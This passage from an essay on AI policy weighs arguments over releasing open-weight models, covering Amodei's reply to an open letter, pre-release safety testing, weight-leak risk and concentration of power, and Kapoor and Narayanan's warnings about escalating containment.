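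Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little to stop terrorists or hackers, who are unlikely to comply. He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

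Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open models, several signatories make money by hosting such models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Neither side's arguments should be accepted on trust.

The letter's comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. When programmers find a flaw in open-source software, they can usually see the faulty lines, correct them and send the correction to users. Researchers can study a model's weights, but they can't yet read them like source code, and a criminal has no reason to install a safer version. Openness helps researchers discover problems, but it is much less effective at removing a dangerous ability from copies people already have.

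Amodei's proposal would replace some guesswork with evidence, but tests alone can't show who gains more from a release. A test may show that a model can find flaws in hospital software, but the harm depends on how fast hospitals repair them. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. Until it is, a strict rule in one country might delay that country's open models without changing *L*.

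### Power in few hands

Under the leak formula, a single holder would be the safest arrangement, because a leak within two years is about four times as likely with five equally careful holders as with one. But the formula leaves out the enormous power a monopoly would have over everyone who needed the model. A company could raise prices, refuse customers or serve one government's interests. A government that controlled the company could use the model for surveillance, and good security would make it harder for outsiders to find out.

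Kapoor and Narayanan expect containment to require more and more control. Open models and public APIs make restrictions on frontier models ineffective within months, so a government determined to contain a capability would next have to license releases and restrict open models. They ask supporters of such measures to specify where they would stop. They also call containment brittle, because one cheaper training method could defeat it while society was still unprepared.

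Amodei also fears concentrated power, but he worries most that an authoritarian state could build the strongest models and use them for military superiority or repression. Publishing weights would do little to prevent this, because a state might train the most dangerous model in secret. Protecting frontier weights from theft would at least deny such a state a shortcut. This protection can therefore limit one government's power while increasing the power of the companies that hold the weights and the government of the country where they are kept.

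Developers can reduce this drawback without publishing their best models. They can give independent researchers and vetted defenders deep access, let more than one body decide who qualifies, and offer an appeal to anyone refused. These measures add accounts that a thief could steal, but a developer can revoke an account, unlike a published file. The developer also still holds the model, so the measures work only as long as someone outside the company can enforce them.
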